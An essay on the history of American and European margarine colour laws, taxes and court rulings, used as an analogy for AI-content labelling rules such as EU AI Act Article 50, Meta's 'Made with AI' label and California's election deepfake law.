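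The Moxley company then tried to prove that palm oil did more than colour its margarine. The oil made up about half of 1% of the product, and the case concerned 284,998 pounds, on which the tax would be about $28,500 at the higher rate and about $700 at the lower. The trial court found that palm oil was wholesome, that it probably improved the margarine's texture slightly and made it behave more like butter in a frying pan, and that it agreed better with the people who ate it. But these benefits were slight, and the company probably would not have used the oil except for its colour. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore ruled against the company in *Moxley v. Hertz* (1910), holding that an ingredient had to serve "for something more substantial than coloration". It thought a looser rule would make the law too easy to evade.

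The Court gave no figure for how much was substantial. A lower court had asked whether the rate depended on the proportion of palm oil or on the manufacturer's intention, and the justices did not specifically answer either question. Their reasoning still involved intention, because it relied on what the company would have done if palm oil had been colourless.

The safest response for a manufacturer was to use so much yellow oil that no court could call the amount slight. According to the Bureau of Internal Revenue's report for 1911, which Dewees quotes, manufacturers had learned over the previous two years to extract peanut, soybean and mustard oils that were naturally yellow and nutritious enough to be real ingredients. The bureau counted almost 2,000 violations of the margarine law that year. It called artificial colouring "a very poor method of determining the tax liability" and asked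 for a single flat rate, but Congress kept the two rates.

Minnesota's 1911 law used wider wording, banning margarine that imitated butter "of any shade or tint of yellow", whether the colour came from a dye or from the ingredients. *State v. Hanson* (Bunn, 1912), a state supreme court opinion, concerned a margarine that Swift & Company had made yellow by its choice of fats alone. Customers preferred it yellow, and a paler version at the same price sold only a tenth as well. Nobody could make a pure white margarine, so the statute's wording covered all margarine. The court struck down the ban because customers could already tell what they were getting from labels, stamped wrappers and restaurant notices, and the colour rule added nothing to that protection. By 1916, however, Minnesota law had in effect banned yellow margarine again.

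### Nut oil and a restored yellow

Nobody disputed that Nut-Z-All, a cooking fat made from coconut and peanut oil, contained butter colouring. Its maker, the Higgins company, argued that it was not margarine, because the margarine tax covered only fats made "in imitation or semblance of butter" or meant for sale as butter. Judge Brown agreed in 1924. He compared the product's general characteristics with those of butter, and colour was only one of them. The company's expert testified that Nut-Z-All tasted of coconut. Its triangular package described it as a nut product for cooking and baking. A government chemist conceded that a family would not take it for butter on the table, though they might in cooking.

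This test relied heavily on honest packaging, which the manufacturer controlled only until the grocer opened the box. A few months after the ruling, a deputy commissioner told the margarine makers' trade body in a letter that Nut-Z-All would remain untaxed even if retailers advertised and sold it as butter. The letter appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. Standard Nut Margarine Co* (1932). The case concerned a Florida company that had gone into business with a similar product, relying on such assurances. Its profit was about three cents a pound, so a ten-cent tax would have ruined it.

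The Court decided for the company because the 1886 definition did not cover fats that contained no animal fat. Brown had raised this point but left it open. Congress had listed "vegetable-oil annotto", meaning a yellow dye prepared in oil. Tax officials had dropped the hyphen and added a comma, which turned one colouring into two ingredients and brought every vegetable oil within the law.

Resemblance was no easier to judge than artificiality. In *John F. Jelke Co. v. United States*, Moss (1927) ruled on "Bakers' Select", a fat made from cottonseed oil, beef fat and skim milk. The manufacturer sold it to bakers, who presumably knew what they were buying. Moss noted that using water instead of milk would have made practically the same product for less money, and inferred that the company used milk to give it a slight semblance of butter. That was enough to make it taxable, although only at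 the quarter-cent rate. His reasoning was much like that in *Moxley*, except that it concerned the smell and flavour of milk rather than the colour of palm oil.

In the Foley case of 1928, a grocer sought a refund of $44 in tax on margarine that contained no dye. Nearly a quarter of the recipe was cottonseed and coconut oil that the manufacturer had hydrogenated, or hardened into a semi-solid fat. Hydrogenation also turned the yellow oil creamy white, so the manufacturer applied a vacuum, heat and agitation until the yellow came back. The inventor attributed the colour's return to a rearrangement of molecules but admitted he couldn't prove it.

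Hough accepted that the main purpose of this last step was colour, but he still found the yellow natural because the oils made up a large part of the food and gave it body, unlike Cliff's palm oil, and because the process restored a colour already in the oil instead of creating one. This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of *McCray*, where the Court had refused to decide by method. Foley's case was decided entirely by method, so a person looking at two equally yellow blocks of margarine could not have told which one was taxed forty times as much.

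### A measured yellow

*An Act To amend the definition of oleomargarine* (1930) closed these gaps. It added fish oil and vegetable oil to the list of ingredients, this time with the comma. It also covered mixtures that did not resemble butter if they had been churned, emulsified or mixed in a liquid and contained salt or more than 1% moisture. Because this rule could cover foods not meant for spreading on bread, Congress exempted mayonnaise, salad dressings and some pastry shortening, along with medicines, lamp oils and cleaning compounds.

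An act of 4 March 1931 then applied the ten-cent rate to all yellow margarine, whether or not anyone had coloured it. The definition of coloured margarine in later food law comes from this tax act, according to the Senate committee's 1949 report. Margarine counts as coloured if it has more than 1.6 degrees of yellow, or of yellow and red together with more yellow than red, on the Lovibond tintometer scale. An observer using a tintometer matches a sample against graded pieces of coloured glass. The California Food and Agricultural Code uses the same figure of 1.6 degrees.

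Dewees considered the problem of artificial colouring settled by this act, and the law does seem to have worked on that point. Inspectors could measure the colour itself, so they no longer needed to know whether it came from palm oil, spring butter or restored cottonseed oil. But the measurement had nothing to do with deception. A grocer who sold well-labelled yellow margarine to willing customers had to stock a product taxed at ten cents, while a restaurant could pass off pale margarine, taxed at a quarter of a cent, as winter butter.

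### What triggers an AI mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act returns to the older kind of test, based on how something was made. Its visible label depends on whether AI has "generated or manipulated" the content. Someone who splices a video by hand, or hires an actor who looks like a politician, may deceive just as many people without coming under the article. The nut fats similarly escaped tax because of their ingredients, even though they could be as yellow as any margarine.

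"Manipulated" could cover almost any modern photograph, since phones and editing programs use AI to sharpen, brighten and remove noise. The article therefore exempts providers from having to add a hidden tracer where their tools perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. "Substantially" raises the same difficulty as it did in *Moxley*, where a margarine maker had to show that palm oil did a lot. The maker of an editing tool instead has to show that its AI does little, so companies will probably describe quite powerful features as assistance.

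The exception for chatbots that are obviously machines depends on what a careful person would notice in the circumstances. Brown asked a similar question about Nut-Z-All when he considered its package, taste and likely use. Both tests have a similar weakness, because the answer can change with the setting. It may be obvious to a customer that they are talking to a machine on a company's website, but not when the same system phones them with a natural voice. The article at least requires an assessment of the context, which the tax officials of 1924 ignored once the manufacturer's package had passed.

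A provider must add a hidden tracer even when the content is obviously AI-made. An AI-made cartoon of a talking teapot needs the tracer but no visible label, because the label is meant for deepfakes, and content counts as a deepfake only if it falsely appears authentic.

The exception for text that a human has reviewed and an editor is responsible for depends entirely on process. Two newspapers could print the same AI-drafted paragraph, and only one would need a label. As with Foley's margarine, inspecting the finished product would not show which one. An official would have to ask for the newspaper's own records of the review. The exception does have a justification that restored yellow lacked, which is that a misled reader can hold a named publisher to account.

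### "Made with AI" on real photographs

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had trouble defining what counts as AI-made before Article 50 applied. In April 2024 it announced that it would label images, video and audio "Made with AI" when it detected industry-standard AI indicators in a file or when the uploader disclosed the use of AI. It began labelling in May.

Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. One of them, the former White House photographer Pete Souza, found it on his picture of a basketball game. Editing programs could write an AI indicator into a file after a small retouch, and Meta's system then gave the photograph the same three-word label as a wholly synthetic scene. This was close to the rule in *McCray*, under which a little dye in one ingredient made the whole product count as artificially coloured. That rule suited a tax with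 two rates, but Meta's label described retouched photographs wrongly and cast doubt on the work of people who had left their metadata intact.

On 1 July 2024 Meta conceded that minor edits had triggered the label and that the label had not always matched people's expectations. It changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. In September it moved the notice into a post's menu when it detected that AI had only edited the content, but kept the label visible on AI-generated content.

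The new wording was more accurate but less informative, since "AI info" could mean almost anything until someone clicked on it. The September change also sorted pictures by the wrong property, whether AI had generated or only edited them. If someone used AI to add a weapon to a real photograph, viewers would have to open a menu to find the notice, while a harmless synthetic landscape would carry its label in plain view. The EU's icons at least keep both kinds of notice visible, though the one for modified content does not distinguish adding a weapon from removing a speck of dust.

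### Could a number settle it?

An equivalent of 1.6 degrees for AI, such as the percentage of pixels it changed or the share of words it wrote, would not reliably track the risk of deception, because a small change can mislead more than a large one. Noise reduction may alter every pixel in a photograph without changing what it shows, while removing one person from the edge of a group may alter 2% of the pixels and falsify the event. An AI system can correct the grammar of every sentence in a witness statement without changing its meaning, or reverse the meaning of a sentence by adding the word "not".

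Yellowness was a better thing to measure than the share of AI work in a picture, because it was what led buyers to mistake margarine for butter, and inspectors could measure it in any sample. The share of AI work depends on how the picture was made, so an inspector would have to recover it from editing records, which a forger can strip or never create, or estimate it with a detector. AI detectors also lack a common scale like the one Lovibond's glasses gave inspectors, and a score of 60% may be the estimated probability that a text is synthetic rather than the proportion that a machine wrote.

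American states have regulated mixtures by percentage, with discouraging results. In the 1930s three cattle-producing states taxed margarine unless it contained enough animal fat: 65% in Minnesota, 50% in Nebraska and 20% in Wyoming. Dewees compared the number of shops licensed to sell uncoloured margarine in 1927–28 and 1936–37. The number fell by about 60% in Minnesota and 16% in Nebraska, and rose by about a quarter in Wyoming. The tax can't account for all of this, because the Depression, among other changes, came in the same years. Nobody had found a point between 20% and 65% at which margarine became more deceptive. The legislatures chose their figures to protect the sellers of animal fat, and a rule that called a work "AI-made" above 50% would probably attract similar lobbying. It would also tempt people to make token edits until they reached 49%.

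Numerical thresholds can still serve narrower purposes. The EU code's exemption for text under 200 tokens is reasonable because it is based on how much text a watermark needs, not on any measure of honesty. For visible labels, a list of operations looks more promising than a percentage. The law could exempt cropping, noise reduction and colour correction by name, and require a label whenever AI adds or removes a person, changes what somebody appears to say or do, or invents an event. Some cases would remain arguable, such as a replaced sky in a news photograph, but a photographer could usually tell in advance whether an edit needed a label.

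Such a list would need regular revision. Congress did not rewrite its definition of margarine to include all-vegetable fats until they had been on the American market for well over a decade, and editing software changes much faster than margarine did.

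## Did the margarine colour laws inform buyers or suppress sales?

The title of New York's 1877 margarine law stated two purposes, "the protection of dairymen" and the prevention of deception in butter sales. American legislatures pursued both for the next ninety years, though fraud explains why they first passed margarine laws much better than why they kept them. The first laws required little more than a label. Bans on yellow margarine gave buyers some information but also made the product less appealing. By the 1930s, several states taxed even white, fully labelled margarine so heavily that most shops stopped selling it.

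### From labels to bans

Pennsylvania also passed a margarine law in 1877, and Maryland followed in 1878. Some butter makers wanted only honest naming. Eastburn Reeder, a member of Pennsylvania's Board of Agriculture, called the first big margarine company "a fair and legitimate business". Dewees quotes him as saying that a margarine better than butter should fetch a higher price, so long as its makers did not sell it as butter.

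These early laws did little, because no official had the job of enforcing them. New York did not create a dairy commissioner until 1884. Pennsylvania passed a more detailed labelling law in 1883, requiring half-inch letters on every tub and a printed label for every retail customer, but repealed it two years later and banned margarine. Missouri had banned it in 1881. According to Dewees, 24 states had margarine laws by May 1886, of which 17 regulated sales and 7 aimed to keep margarine out completely.

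Legislators turned to bans because labels had not stopped the fraud, but the bans also caught sellers who had labelled their goods. In July 1885 a dealer named Powell sold two packages of margarine in Harrisburg. He had marked them "Oleomargarine Butter", as the earlier law required, and did not pass them off as butter. A Pennsylvania court still fined him $100, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1888.

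In August 1886 Congress taxed all margarine at two cents a pound, whatever its colour, and charged manufacturers and dealers annual fees. It also required the word "oleomargarine" on every package. Dairymen had campaigned for federal action, but the act weakened the state bans because the courts reasoned that a product Congress taxed must be a lawful article of commerce. In 1898 the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not keep out margarine that arrived from another state in its original package.

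States could still regulate colour. New Jersey seems to have passed the first ban on yellow margarine, in 1886, and such bans became common after 1893. The Supreme Court upheld them in 1894, even for margarine from other states.

### What yellow told the buyer

A ban on yellow margarine reserved the colour yellow as a built-in mark for butter, instead of adding a mark to the imitation.

Reason's *The milk man cometh, and the Constitution goeth* points out that dairymen had long dyed winter butter to look like the best "June butter", and the 1886 act still counted it as butter. If the law had banned dye in both butter and margarine, both would have been pale in January, and buyers could have learned very little from colour. Letting only dairymen use dye did make yellow more informative, but it also let them keep making winter butter look richer than it was.

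Five states required pink margarine. Dewees dates the laws to 1885 in New Hampshire, 1886 in Vermont, 1891 in Minnesota and West Virginia, and 1897 in South Dakota. Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink* gives 1884 for Vermont and 1891 for both New Hampshire and South Dakota. The Columbian's *Why Minn. once required margarine to be pink* quotes an 1887 *Minneapolis Tribune* editorial that supported the idea as a consumer measure, arguing that pink "would effectively protect the public from deception" and leave butter makers with nothing to complain about.

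MNopedia reports that Minnesota's law requiring margarine to be coloured pink stopped all margarine sales in the state in the 1890s. The colour would have made margarine hard to mistake for butter, but with no sales it informed hardly anyone. The Supreme Court struck down the pink laws in 1898.

### Twenty-six states or thirty-two?

Accounts disagree about how many states had colour laws by 1898. Zócalo Public Square gives 26, and the Science History Institute gives 32 of the 45 states. The larger figure is better documented. A 1900 House committee report, reprinted in the U.S. Congress volume on the oleomargarine bill, names 32 states that forbade yellow margarine and puts their share of the national population at four-fifths.

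The two counts may differ mainly because of the pink laws. Zócalo Public Square treats the pink-law states as a separate group that went further than the 26, while the committee's list includes all five of them. Adding five to 26 gives 31, and one new law between 1898 and 1900 would account for the remaining difference. This explanation is only an inference. The committee wanted a tougher federal law, which gave it a reason to count generously, but it did name the states it counted.

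Dewees also found 32 states with bans on yellow margarine in January 1939, but the matching totals are a coincidence. Her list leaves out six states that were on the committee's, including Virginia and Colorado, and adds six others, including Florida and Montana.

Margarine still reached states that had bans. According to Treasury figures, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Ohio and New Jersey, all on the committee's list, together received about 45 million pounds of it in the year to June 1899. The committee believed that dealers sold four-fifths of all coloured margarine illegally. At that stage, the typical colour law did little to inform buyers or suppress sales.

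### The ten-cent tax

Dairy organisations then asked Congress to pass the Grout bill, which would let states apply their laws to margarine as soon as it crossed their borders, even in its original package. The bill would also raise the tax on margarine coloured like butter to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on other margarine to a quarter of a cent.

Opening the House debate on 7 December 1900, Representative Henry of Connecticut complained that shops, even in Washington's markets, sold margarine in wrappers marked "Clover Hill Creamery" and "Crystal Spring Dairy". The best margarine cost about ten cents a pound ready for sale, including the existing tax, and customers who believed it was butter often paid 25 cents or more. Henry argued that, with that margin, no one could say a ten-cent tax would end the trade. But he also called the tax indispensable to protect dairying from "disastrous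 competition" (Congressional Record, 1900).

His own figures suggest that the tax would fall hardest on honest sellers. Without the old tax, the best margarine cost about eight cents, so the new ten-cent tax would bring yellow margarine to about 18 cents before the grocer's markup. A grocer who passed it off as butter at 25 cents could still make seven cents, but one who sold it openly to people who wanted something much cheaper than butter would lose most of his price advantage.

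Congress passed the measure in May 1902. Output, as the Bureau of Internal Revenue recorded it, fell sharply and then recovered:

| Year | Total (million pounds) | Taxed as coloured | Taxed as uncoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 105 | single rate | single rate |
| 1902 | 126 | single rate | single rate |
| 1903 | 73 | 5.7 | 67.6 |
| 1904 | 50 | 3.8 | 46.4 |
| 1910 | 142 | 6.2 | 135.7 |
| 1914 | 144 | 6.4 | 137.6 |

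Production dropped by 60% in two years, partly because of the tax and partly because butter was comparatively cheap in 1903 and 1904. Margarine sales had always followed the price of butter, and they recovered as it rose from 1905. Manufacturers had also learned to make margarine yellow with nut and seed oils, and they sold white margarine with dye for the customer to mix in. As a result, much of the "uncoloured" margarine in the table was yellow when people ate it.

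The fall in sales after 1902 fits the dairymen's account as well as it fits suppression. If most buyers of yellow margarine had thought it was butter, sales ought to have collapsed once sellers could no longer fool them so cheaply. The Senate committee had taken roughly this view. It conceded that some working men knowingly bought yellow margarine out of pride, but believed that far more people were unknowingly paying butter prices for it.

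Some people who knew they were eating margarine still wanted it yellow, and they bought it white and mixed in the dye at home. Some of the fall in sales after the tax could therefore have come from informed customers. The sales figures alone can't show how many of the lost customers had been deceived.

### Taxes on white margarine

From 1929 states adopted margarine taxes that had even less to do with colour than the earlier laws. Utah taxed white margarine at five cents a pound and yellow at ten, and by June 1935 half the states had such a tax. Dewees notes that supporters of the newer laws said openly that the purpose was to protect dairying.

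She compared the number of shops licensed to sell uncoloured margarine in 1927–28, before these taxes, with the number in 1936–37. The number fell from 8,993 to 14 in Washington and Wisconsin, which charged 15 cents a pound on all margarine, and by about 91% in the four states that charged ten cents. It rose by about 11% across the states with no such tax, so the Depression can hardly explain the difference. Licence counts don't measure sales, and some shops may have kept selling margarine without a licence, but Washington and Wisconsin had almost no legal outlets left.

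Other states taxed only margarine made with oils that were not on a list of domestic products. Cotton farmers had begun to see margarine as a market for their crop, and most cotton-growing states used this tax to push manufacturers from imported coconut oil to cottonseed oil. The number of licensed shops in those states grew by about 60%.

### Repeal and the last bans

Margarine makers' switch from coconut oil to domestic vegetable oils helped to end the federal tax. In 1933 coconut oil made up 75% of the fats in American margarine. By 1937 domestic vegetable oils supplied almost 65%, so dairy farmers who attacked margarine were now attacking the market for other farmers' crops. MNopedia describes agriculture's united front as crumbling.

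The Senate Committee on Finance also made a consumer argument for repeal in 1949. It concluded that federal food law already required clear labels on margarine sold across state lines, and that little danger of confusion remained in those sales. It recommended extending the labelling rules to restaurants and to margarine sold in the state that produced it, and letting manufacturers use any harmless colour. By then the taxes were expected to raise $16 million a year. Congress repealed them in 1950 and in effect returned to relying on labels.

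According to American Heritage's *Time Machine*, 15 states had prohibited yellow margarine, and all but two had lifted their restrictions by 1955. In 1957 Americans ate more margarine than butter per person for the first time.

Wartime shortages and rationing did more than repeal to move many households from butter to margarine, and margarine's lower price kept them buying it. Butter consumption had already fallen from 16.6 pounds a person in 1938 to 8.7 in 1952, while margarine had reached 7.7 pounds. The colour laws could hold margarine sales down for decades, but they could not do so during a long butter shortage. In Minneapolis, margarine consumption rose from half a pound a person in 1938 to 6.8 pounds in 1952, even though Minnesota still banned yellow margarine and taxed the white kind.

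Minnesota legalised yellow margarine in 1963 and Wisconsin in 1967. Canada was stricter. It banned all margarine in 1886 and did not lift the ban for good until 1949, after which some provinces kept their own restrictions. Ontario had only recently allowed yellow margarine when Dupré published her comparison of the two countries in 1999. Quebec still had margarine laws in 2007, according to Lafayette College's *Oleomargarine Legislation*, and ended its ban on yellow margarine in 2008.

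### Consumer protection or a crippled rival?

The case for the colour laws starts with the failure of labels, which left the colour of the fat as the only sign that people saw at the table. James Faust, Pennsylvania's dairy and food commissioner, thought in 1914 that his state's colour limit had worked. "The people who want butter, get it," he wrote, and those who wanted margarine got it at a relatively lower price than before and were buying more of it than ever. Faust was defending a law he enforced, but the national output figures are consistent with his claim that people were buying more margarine.

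Dupré explains the severity of the laws through the interest-group theory of government, which holds that a group whose members each have a lot at stake will lobby, while a much larger group whose members each lose a little will not. A House committee argued in the 1880s that cheap imitations threatened to ruin the four to five million Americans in the dairy business. A shopper who paid a few cents more for a pound of fat had far less reason to write to a congressman. The legal scholar Geoffrey Miller applied the same framework to this history in *Public Choice at the Dawn of the Special Interest State* (1989). Public choice is the study of politics with the tools of economics.

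The theory can hold even if the fraud was real. AIER, a free-market research institute, says in its summary of Dupré's work that margarine producers often mislabelled their goods, but that dairy producers were not satisfied with proper labels and also lobbied for bans and taxes. Only cases where protecting buyers and protecting dairymen required different laws can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

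In 1900 Congress could choose between stricter labelling and a tax on yellow margarine. The House minority's substitute bill would have required the name to be pressed into every block and increased the penalties for violators. That would have addressed the complaint about unmarked wrappers without making yellow margarine more expensive. The majority preferred the tax, and some of the tax's supporters were open about why. Wisconsin's food commissioner testified that there was "no use beating about the bush" and that they wanted to drive margarine manufacturers out of business. The president of the National Dairy Union called the ten-cent rate "repressive taxation". The bill's opponents collected these remarks for their report, but they were quoting testimony given to the committee.

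Congress was also more lenient with an imitation made from cow's milk than with margarine. Processors bought rancid butter, melted it, blew air through it to remove the smell and churned it again with fresh milk. Michigan's dairy commissioner complained that dealers sold tons of this "renovated" butter under false pretences. The 1902 act required makers of renovated butter to mark it and pay $50 a year, but put no tax on each pound. Congress did tax butter at ten cents a pound if processors had treated it with chemicals or mixed in other fats. But it considered a label and inspection enough for renovated butter, even though buyers could mistake it for fresh butter as easily as they could mistake margarine.

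Wisconsin provides the plainest evidence that these laws were meant to suppress sales. In 1925 its legislature banned any butter substitute that combined milk with other fats, which covered practically all margarine. The state supreme court struck the law down in 1926 and found that nobody had sold margarine as butter in Wisconsin for many years. The legislature responded in 1932 with a tax of six cents a pound on white margarine as well as yellow, and raised it to 15 cents in 1935. If the laws had been meant to prevent fraud, they should have become milder as fraud declined.

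Some deception continued. Between 1928 and 1930 the Federal Trade Commission got margarine makers to drop slogans such as "churned especially for lovers of good butter". In 1925 it had also ordered members of a creamery association to stop obstructing margarine sales, after they told a county's shops and residents that butter substitutes were harmful to health.

Referendums give a rough idea of what the people these laws supposedly protected thought of them. Voters rejected margarine taxes in Oregon in 1932 and 1933, in California in 1926 and 1936, and in Colorado, where the tax was 15 cents, in 1932. Oklahoma's voters kept their tax, however, and margarine companies presumably campaigned as hard as dairymen did.

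This evidence supports the consumer-protection account of the first labelling laws and, in part, of the bans on yellow margarine, because shoppers were being cheated and labels had failed to prevent it. The interest-group account is a much better explanation of the pink laws, the size of the 1902 tax and, above all, the taxes on white margarine.

### Who would gain from AI labels?

Butter producers demanded that margarine be marked, and margarine producers resisted. Documented positions on AI labels are less clearly divided between the two sides. Several of the largest AI companies have signed the marking section of the EU's voluntary code, but this is weak evidence that they wanted the rules, because Article 50 binds them anyway and signing makes it easier to show compliance. In the United States, AI executives have backed an approach that favours self-regulation.

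Photographers, much like the dairymen, sell the genuine article, yet they objected when Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on their retouched pictures. Butter makers coloured their winter butter, and would no doubt have protested if inspectors had stamped it "artificially coloured". The free-speech group FIRE, which is not a competitor, opposes many AI labelling bills on constitutional and practical grounds.

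A rule can benefit companies that did not lobby for it. Large AI companies may benefit from the cost of compliance, because California's rules on hidden disclosures now bind small developers too, and a large company can spread the cost over far more users. Big margarine manufacturers had a similar advantage, since they could afford a $600 licence more easily than small ones.

New York's rule on synthetic performers in advertisements may benefit actors and models. It covers only figures that resemble no identifiable person, so it does not protect anybody's likeness. Viewers learn from the disclosure that no human played the role, and advertisers may also become less willing to replace human performers. As with yellow margarine, a drop in the use of synthetic performers would not by itself show whether the rule worked by informing viewers or by discouraging advertisers.

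None of these laws taxes synthetic content or bans it from looking real, so they are closer to New York's 1877 law than to the Grout bill. A campaign for AI labels would start to resemble the dairymen's if its backers rejected a label that informed people well and pushed for one that made AI content unattractive.

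## How unwelcome a mark may the law impose?

A legislature may order sellers to mark a product either to inform buyers or to drive the product off the market, so courts have had to decide when a mark goes beyond informing. In the leading margarine case on this point, an agent of Swift & Company sold a ten-pound package in Manchester, New Hampshire. The package met all the state's labelling rules, but the margarine was the colour of butter, and the law required it to be pink. A court fined the agent $100.

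In *Collins v. New Hampshire* (1898), a majority of the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction. New Hampshire allowed the sale of margarine only if it was pink, and the justices considered the law's natural effect as well as its wording. They held that permission to sell, on a condition that would stop anyone from buying, "amounts in law to a prohibition". They reasoned that a state that could require pink could also require blue or black, or make manufacturers add something harmless that smelled disgusting. They cited no sales figures because they thought the result was obvious. Margarine sales in Minnesota stopped under the same rule, which suggests they were right.

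### Yellow dye and pink dye

The Court had upheld a different colour rule in *Plumley v. Massachusetts* (1894). Plumley, the agent of another Illinois manufacturer, had sold a ten-pound package of margarine in Boston, and he too was fined $100. Both sides agreed that the package carried every marking that state and federal law required. His offence was selling margarine dyed to look like yellow butter. Massachusetts still allowed people to sell undyed margarine in a form that made clear to customers what it was.

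Justice Harlan, writing for the majority of the US Supreme Court, held that the statute "compels the sale of oleomargarine for what it really is". In his view, the dye was meant to deceive shoppers who did not study the label, and it could make margarine more attractive only by deluding them into thinking they had butter. But customers later dyed white margarine at home, which suggests that they liked the colour even when they knew what they were eating.

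The two cases were otherwise very similar, since each involved a fully labelled package of margarine dyed like butter. Massachusetts required sellers to leave out a dye, which left them with a pale but ordinary-looking fat to sell. New Hampshire required them to add one, which made the product repulsive. But a seller who left out the yellow could also lose most of his trade, as Swift found in Minnesota. *Plumley* and *Collins* together apparently allowed a state to shrink the margarine market a great deal, provided it did not abolish it, though the Court never said how large a loss would be too large.

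The judges in *Plumley* also did not require proof that a gentler mark had failed. They affirmed a ruling by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, *Commonwealth v. Huntley* (1892), which recounts that the state had earlier let people sell margarine of any colour if they marked it properly. The legislature then banned yellow margarine because it decided that the product led to too much fraud. The Massachusetts judges presumed that the legislators had investigated fully and had reasonable grounds. They compared yellow margarine to a cigar that appears to be all tobacco but is mostly something else.

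### A ruling about trade between states

None of these cases concerned free speech. The manufacturers argued that the Constitution gives Congress, not the states, the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the Court decided both *Plumley* and *Collins* on that question.

*Collins* followed directly from *Schollenberger v. Pennsylvania*, which the US Supreme Court decided on the same day. Pennsylvania had banned margarine in 1885. Schollenberger, a Philadelphia wholesaler, sold a man a forty-pound tub from Rhode Island, and a jury found that both men knew what was in it. The state argued that it had to ban the product because no covering, label or mark could keep the final consumer from being deceived. The Court ruled that a state may pass laws against fraud but may not totally exclude a wholesome product from another state.

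The Court left the same Pennsylvania statute in force for margarine made in Pennsylvania. It had upheld Powell's conviction under that statute ten years earlier, and it saw no conflict between the two rulings because Powell's margarine had not crossed a state line. A New Hampshire manufacturer who challenged the state's pink-colouring requirement would presumably have lost for the same reason. Even for imported margarine, *Schollenberger* protected only the importer's first sale, in the original package.

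Congress could also withdraw this protection. The Court pointed out that in 1890 Congress had let states apply their own liquor laws to imported liquor, but had passed no such law for margarine. Congress passed one in 1902, which removed most of the legal basis for *Collins*, so a manufacturer challenging a pink law after that would have needed another argument.

Justices Harlan and Gray dissented in both cases. They thought judges should not overrule a legislature that was satisfied that only a complete ban would protect people from deception. Harlan's dissents were consistent with his opinion in *Plumley*, which had also deferred to the legislature.

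*Collins* is therefore a poor precedent for an AI company today, but its reasoning is still useful. It shows that a court can consider how a mark will affect the product, even when the statute describes the mark as a mere condition of sale.

### Cubes and "chocolate substitute" in Europe

Belgium required shops to sell margarine in cube-shaped packs so that people could tell it from butter. This was far milder than requiring pink dye, and Belgians evidently kept buying margarine. A German manufacturer's dispute with a Belgian company over the rule reached a regional court in Hamburg, which referred it to the European Court of Justice.

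In *Rau v De Smedt* (1982), the European Court of Justice accepted that a country may try to prevent confusion between butter and margarine. But it held that Belgium could not require cube-shaped packaging for margarine lawfully made and sold in another member state, because a label would protect consumers just as well and obstruct trade less. This test is harder for a government to pass than the one in *Collins*, because the manufacturer had to show only that the rule hindered imports more than necessary, not that it made margarine unsaleable.

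A label's wording, however, can put buyers off much as the dye did. Italy reserved the name "chocolate" for products containing no vegetable fat other than cocoa butter, so British, Irish and Danish manufacturers who used other fats had to call their product "chocolate substitute". In 2003 the same court ruled against Italy. The word "substitute" made the product sound inferior, whereas a neutral statement that it contained other vegetable fats would have told buyers what they needed to know.

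Both rulings limit what one country may demand of another's goods. The EU's AI Act applies in every member state, so its labels do not divide the market the way Belgium's cube did. If a single country required its own, larger icon on top of the EU's rules, its government would probably have to explain why the common label was not enough.

### When a label is compelled speech

American companies that object to a label now usually rely on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court did not extend the amendment to ordinary advertising until the 1970s, so margarine sellers could have made little use of it.

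The basic test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still have to pay court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that risk. The test lets a state require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it offers, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The standard is lenient, and most required marks on consumer goods would meet it.

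The Court limited this leniency in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required pregnancy centres, most of them opposed to abortion, to post notices. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test to this notice because it concerned other providers' services and a controversial subject.

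California required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements, in as many as thirteen languages, that they were not licensed medical facilities. The statement was true and was about the centres themselves, but a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to surround those two words with a 29-word government statement. The Court held that California had not shown a real problem that justified the notice, and that the notice would drown out the centre's own message. A factual mark can therefore fail because of its size or repetition.

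The dispute in *Ocheesee Creamery v. Putnam* (2017) was closer to the margarine disputes. A small Florida dairy sold skim milk with nothing added. Skimming removes most of the vitamin A along with the cream. Florida would not let the dairy call the product "skim milk" unless it put the vitamin back, though it would allow "imitation" skim milk. A federal appeals court ruled for the dairy because the state had gone further than necessary. It could have allowed the name and required a notice about the missing vitamin.

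Unlike margarine, this product came straight from a cow and was an imitation only under the state's definition. An AI law with too broad a definition could likewise class real photographs as AI-made, as Meta's "Made with AI" label did with retouched ones. Photographers had no First Amendment claim against Meta because it chose the label itself, but they might have one if a state had required it.

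### California's label for election deepfakes

American courts have struck down one AI label. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video on X, where his post drew over 100 million views. Governor Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal. Newsom signed AB 2839 on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

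Starting 120 days before an election, the law banned knowingly and maliciously distributing realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. Satire and parody were lawful only with a label saying the content was manipulated. In a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

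A label of that size would have covered the whole frame of Kohls's video. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked nearly all of the law. He held that the label would fail even under the more lenient test the Supreme Court had applied in *NIFLA*, because it would drown out the joke. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" but suggested that a more carefully drafted labelling rule might survive. At that stage he left one provision in place, which required audio recordings to carry a spoken disclosure at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between. An hour-long recording would carry about thirty of these notices, so he evidently did not object to interruption as such.

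New Hampshire's half-inch letters never caused this problem because they were printed on the tub, not on the margarine. A label on a video covers part of the content, and a larger label covers more of it. AB 2839 also set the disclaimer's minimum size relative to the other text in the video, so a satirist who filled the screen with a large caption would have had to add a disclaimer in letters just as large.

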